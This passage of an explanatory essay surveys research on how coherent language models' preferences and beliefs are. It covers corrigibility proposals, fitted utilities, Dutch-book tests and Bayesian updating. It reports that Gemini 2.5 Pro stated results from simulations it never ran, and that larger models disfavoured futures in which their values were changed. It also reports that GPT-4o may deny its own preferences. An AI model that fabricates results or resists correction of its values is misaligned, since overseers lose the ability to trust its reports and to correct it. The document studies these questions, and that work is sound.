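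Some recent proposals make an AI accept correction without relying on uncertainty about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to turn an existing goal into one under which an AI accepts updates. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi uses a small set of utilities in strict priority order, and proves that they make an AI corrigible in a version of the partially observable off-switch game. Either kind of AI would still have a reason to accept correction after it finished learning what people want. Its designers would still have to specify that reason correctly, but Carey argues that it is safer to depend on one small, verifiable component than on an entire prior and reward function.

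## What measurements of language models show

The forecasts about goals and shutdown concern possible future AI, but researchers can already test language models, the programs behind chatbots, for the consistency that the theorems describe. Most tests collect many choices or probabilities from a model and check whether a single utility function or probability function fits them.

### Utility functions fitted to forced choices

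In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel out any habit of favouring one position.

They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes *x* and *y* have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), then:

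P(the model chooses *x*) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. These fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues also picked sets of three outcomes at random and checked for circular preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of such sets, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. This is strong evidence that a ranking describes most of their answers, but it doesn't show that the models can't be exploited. A money pump requires only one circle, and 500 outcomes form more than 20 million sets of three, so even one circle per thousand sets would leave about 20,000.

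In a separate test of lotteries, the researchers compared a model's utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing with the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The difference shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when one option was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

The utilities fitted to the models' choices matched their answers to open questions less well. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions like which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

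Some of the fitted utilities were ones that developers would not want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. More capable models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

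### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect anything besides survey answers. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

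Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promise.

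| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 comparisons before ties were excluded, is indistinguishable from chance. The plea for effort improved the models' work, so they were not already writing as well as they could.

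An agent would presumably try harder if it wanted the high-ranked outcome, believed the promise and could raise its chance of winning. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. The drop in quality for harmful outcomes is some evidence against this, but training may have taught the models to react to harmful content whether or not it is real.

If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Bales treats them, these models have consistent dispositions to answer a certain type of question. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that this consistency is not evidence of motives that affect the models' other behaviour. However, how well the preferences predict other behaviour may depend on the behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but results for task performance were mixed.

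### Statements that vary by degree

If someone prefers A to B, they should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They built a seven-step ladder around each of 100 statements from the list Mazeika and colleagues had used. A ladder about a medical treatment might run from relieving a few symptoms to curing the disease.

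Each step was compared with the same 30 statements, with 20 trials per pair. A model passed the test for a given ladder and statement if it chose each step at least as often as every lower step. The table shows the share of 3,000 such tests that three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed. With reasoning on, a model works through the question in writing before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
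|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the middle-sized one did best in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are and that coherence does not simply emerge with capability.

The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A single dip of five percentage points anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, so a model can fail even if its preferences mostly rise as they should. But a statement so unattractive that the model never chooses it at any of the seven steps passes, because a rate that stays at zero never dips. Comparing the models is more informative, since all three were tested on the same statements.

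Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, people revised the faulty ones, and the researchers kept only ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could reliably recover. These checks make ambiguous steps a less likely cause of the failures, but they also mean another AI's judgment helped decide what counted as an improvement.

### Gambles and portfolios

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Models across several families and sizes complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering.

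The researchers then studied how one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, chose between sure amounts and gambles. An agent that maximizes its expected winnings would take a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Qwen3 followed this rule closely, switching to the gamble almost exactly where its average payout equaled the sure amount. Coherence doesn't require this, because a coherent agent may value the first $5 more than each later $5.

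Qwen3 departed from the theory when the odds were unknown. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to a bet for the same prize on an unknown mixture. One such choice is consistent with thinking that the unknown mixture is unfavourable, but no single credence can explain why an agent would avoid the mixture whichever side it was betting on.

Emotional instructions changed the model's attitude to risk far more than its consistency. A prompt describing mild fear made it refuse every gamble but only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms. A few words can therefore replace one fairly consistent set of preferences with another, so a utility function fitted under one prompt may not describe the model under a different one.

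*Sparks of Rationality* measures choices after reasoning. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) instead made 12 models choose an investment immediately, by producing a single letter. Each investment had a stated average return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies.

A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, *u*, and chooses at random according to the scores. With a setting τ, called the temperature, the probability of option *i* is:

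P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A language model uses the softmax formula to turn its options' scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, for example, an option that scores one point more than its only alternative has a 73% chance of being chosen. Buchanan and Foster point out that economists use the same formula for a shopper whose utilities include random noise, so the scores can serve as direct measurements of utility.

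The models almost always rejected investments with lower returns and higher risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. All 12 were risk-averse, to different degrees. But moving an option to another place on the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These changes reversed a choice only when the two options were close.

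Two of the study's test names can mislead readers. "Completeness" is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters, which it can do without having a preference. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" concerns adding options to a menu, while the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries. The results therefore support transitivity for this type of choice, but the study does not test the more disputed axioms, completeness and independence.

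Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to adopt chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. So developers can train a particular preference into a model as well as measure one, at least in a narrow task.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test, which a model passes if one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce its average numerical judgments about a person's preferences. The title reports a negative result, but this doesn't rule out every utility function, because measuring utility in dollars assumes that an extra dollar always has the same value.

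### Errors that vary between attempts

The "hot mess" study from Anthropic uses "incoherence" for a different property. Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, while variance measures how much its answers differ from one another:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

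Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 and 11 equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model with the smaller error gets the highest possible incoherence score. A model that stated the same circular preferences every time would have no variance, but it would violate transitivity. Conversely, a model that chose at random between two equally valued options would break no axiom. Calculating the measure also requires a correct answer, which the axioms don't supply for preferences.

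Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. In larger Qwen3 models, variance's share was lower than in smaller ones on easy questions but about the same or higher on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

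Hägele and colleagues suggest in their summary that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with almost no bias and only slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent, yet could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. It also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger.

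In a reply written on their behalf, the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, explained that the measure is separate from both the total error and the consistency of successful attempts.

The objection about goals is sound, since a share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is. The finding about length is still relevant to the argument that long tasks require consistency. It suggests that when these models failed at long tasks, they tended to fail differently each time, which a fixed wrong goal would not produce.

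### Betting against a model's forecasts

A researcher can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent by looking for bets that would guarantee a profit against them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measured this profit when a model's forecasts broke particular rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed a way to check every implication of the probability laws at once, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied it to 15 models.

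Researchers gave language models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within various ranges. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate conversation. They then calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting a total of $1 at prices based on the model's answers.

In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small loss and 0.3833 to a small gain, but 0.8167 to either one happening. The first two add up to only 0.7833. With tickets that pay $1, a bookmaker who bought a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would gain 1.1 cents whatever happened. The smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent is the same size, moving each of the three probabilities by about 0.011.

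The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although accuracy varied much less than coherence. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 are all newer than GPT-OSS-120B, but none had a lower average. Greater general capability therefore didn't guarantee greater coherence on this task.

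GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five passes 95% of the time, so its inconsistencies were mostly not random. Its forecasts became less coherent when questions about combinations of two stocks or several days were added, and when the person asking made irrelevant remarks, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. In the worst cases, these remarks increased the guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts about tenfold.

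When GPT-OSS-120B had to answer all 14 questions in one conversation, the profit fell almost to zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern with 30 sets of questions about future events. In separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the sets. Within one conversation, violations fell to 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set for Gemma 4 31B.

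Whether these models are coherent therefore depends on what counts as one agent. *Revealed Rationality* recommends testing within a single role, because there is no obvious reason for a model to give the same probabilities in different roles. Inconsistency between separate conversations in the same role is harder to excuse. If a company let thousands of copies of a model trade on its behalf, a rival could buy from one copy and sell to another at a higher price, and the company would lose money even if each copy were consistent.

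Arbital predicts that people will be unable to foresee large lapses in a sufficiently optimized system. Given these results, people can foresee that an irrelevant remark will tend to make the models' forecasts less consistent. Either these models have not been optimized enough for the prediction to apply, or their training did not penalize this type of mistake. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for consistency across whole sets of questions.

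### Learning from evidence

To test whether models also conditionalize, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds in which a model had to identify a protein from the results of experiments. The prompt stated the prior probabilities and the exact odds of each result, so the researchers could calculate the right answer.

Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true protein was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, several models calculated almost exactly the right probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

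A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but without access to a computer it reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could write and run code, its estimates were close to the correct probabilities.

These experiments show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when someone supplies the numbers. Filbry and colleagues also tested models' own estimates in a game of Twenty Questions about animals. They asked a model how likely each answer would be for each animal, then checked whether its later probabilities agreed with those estimates. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

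Other evidence is less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) studied how models learn from examples in a prompt. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as refuting the hypothesis that this learning is Bayesian. Filbry and colleagues report that the study found models violating exchangeability, the requirement that the order of equivalent examples not matter.

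*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) considers a model that answers the same question repeatedly and sees its earlier answers. If the model's belief is consistent, its prediction for an answer far in the future should be the same as its prediction for the next one. If the two differ, its belief will drift merely because it reads its own output.

Long interactions can also make updating worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B play repeated games and compared its changes in belief with those Bayesian updating would produce. Its internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. In the early rounds, its stated beliefs followed Bayesian updating less closely than its internal beliefs did.

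The comparison uses the correlation between actual and ideal updates. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) calls this type of measure a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The size of the updates also matters, because the correlation can be high even if every update is half the proper size.

### Updates that an observer can predict

He and colleagues turned conservation of expected evidence, which they call the martingale property, into a test of models' reasoning. They recorded a model's confidence in a claim before and after a step of reasoning, then fitted a line through the results:

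Change in confidence = *M* × earlier confidence + a constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero on average. If it is 0.1, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.8 will tend to gain 0.05 more than one that starts at 0.3. The reasoning then tends to reinforce the model's initial leaning.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasts instead, no score differed significantly from zero.

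Combinations with scores further from zero also produced less accurate forecasts. If reasoning makes a model more confident but no more accurate, the remedy is to improve the reasoning. As with Christensen's drug, the model shouldn't start out with that higher confidence.

The Martingale Score measures how well an observer can predict a forecaster's changes in belief from many past cases. Conservation of expected evidence, the rule that coherence implies, requires only that the forecaster itself expect no net change. If events that a forecaster considers 80% likely happen 95% of the time, good evidence will usually raise its estimates for those events. An observer can predict this, but the forecaster may still expect no net change, so its credences could be coherent but poorly calibrated.

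Confidence is also hard to measure. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how confident each passage of reasoning sounded, and its judgments correlated well with those of other models and two people. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy measurements bias this kind of score. If a judge rates a model's initial confidence 0.1 too high, the next change will look 0.1 too low. Independent errors lower the slope, so they can't explain the positive scores and may hide part of the effect.

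He and colleagues did not let the models search for new evidence, and they did not systematically study models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Their results mainly concern how models' stated confidence changes through thinking. Logical induction illustrates that even a good reasoner with limited computing power may change its mind by thinking, but easily detected patterns in those changes should not persist.

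### Choices without a third option

Most tests of preferences require a model to pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of greater completeness. But indifference also satisfies completeness, and a model can give a definite answer even when it has a preferential gap. If a model with such a gap chooses each option half the time, the fitted utilities will be equal, as though it were indifferent.

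A small improvement to one option would help distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options. An indifferent model would then prefer the improved option, while a model that cannot compare the two may still have no preference. The ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built contain such improvements, but they score every reversal as incoherence. A model that picks A over B and then B over a better version of A may have circular preferences, or it may be unable to compare B with either version of A.

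*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends". It reports how often they give these answers but excludes them when ranking the models' values, so the ranking covers only the dilemmas in which the model picked a side.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models received a description of someone's preferences that left two bundles of goods incomparable. They almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. The experiment tested reasoning about another person's preferences, but it suggests that a model's confident choice is weak evidence that it has a preference of its own, even when it is allowed to abstain.

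*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) separates two questions that researchers often combine: whether a model's stated probabilities obey the laws of probability, and whether its decisions reflect them. A model could act on stated probabilities that contradict one another, or state consistent probabilities and ignore them when it acts.

Developers have released more capable models since these experiments, and the effect of reasoning gives some grounds to expect the newer models to score better on similar tests. But in these experiments, models only answered short questions or worked on set tasks. No model had its own resources and a long series of trades in which it could lose them, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about whether a model would detect that its trades were returning it to its starting position with fewer resources.
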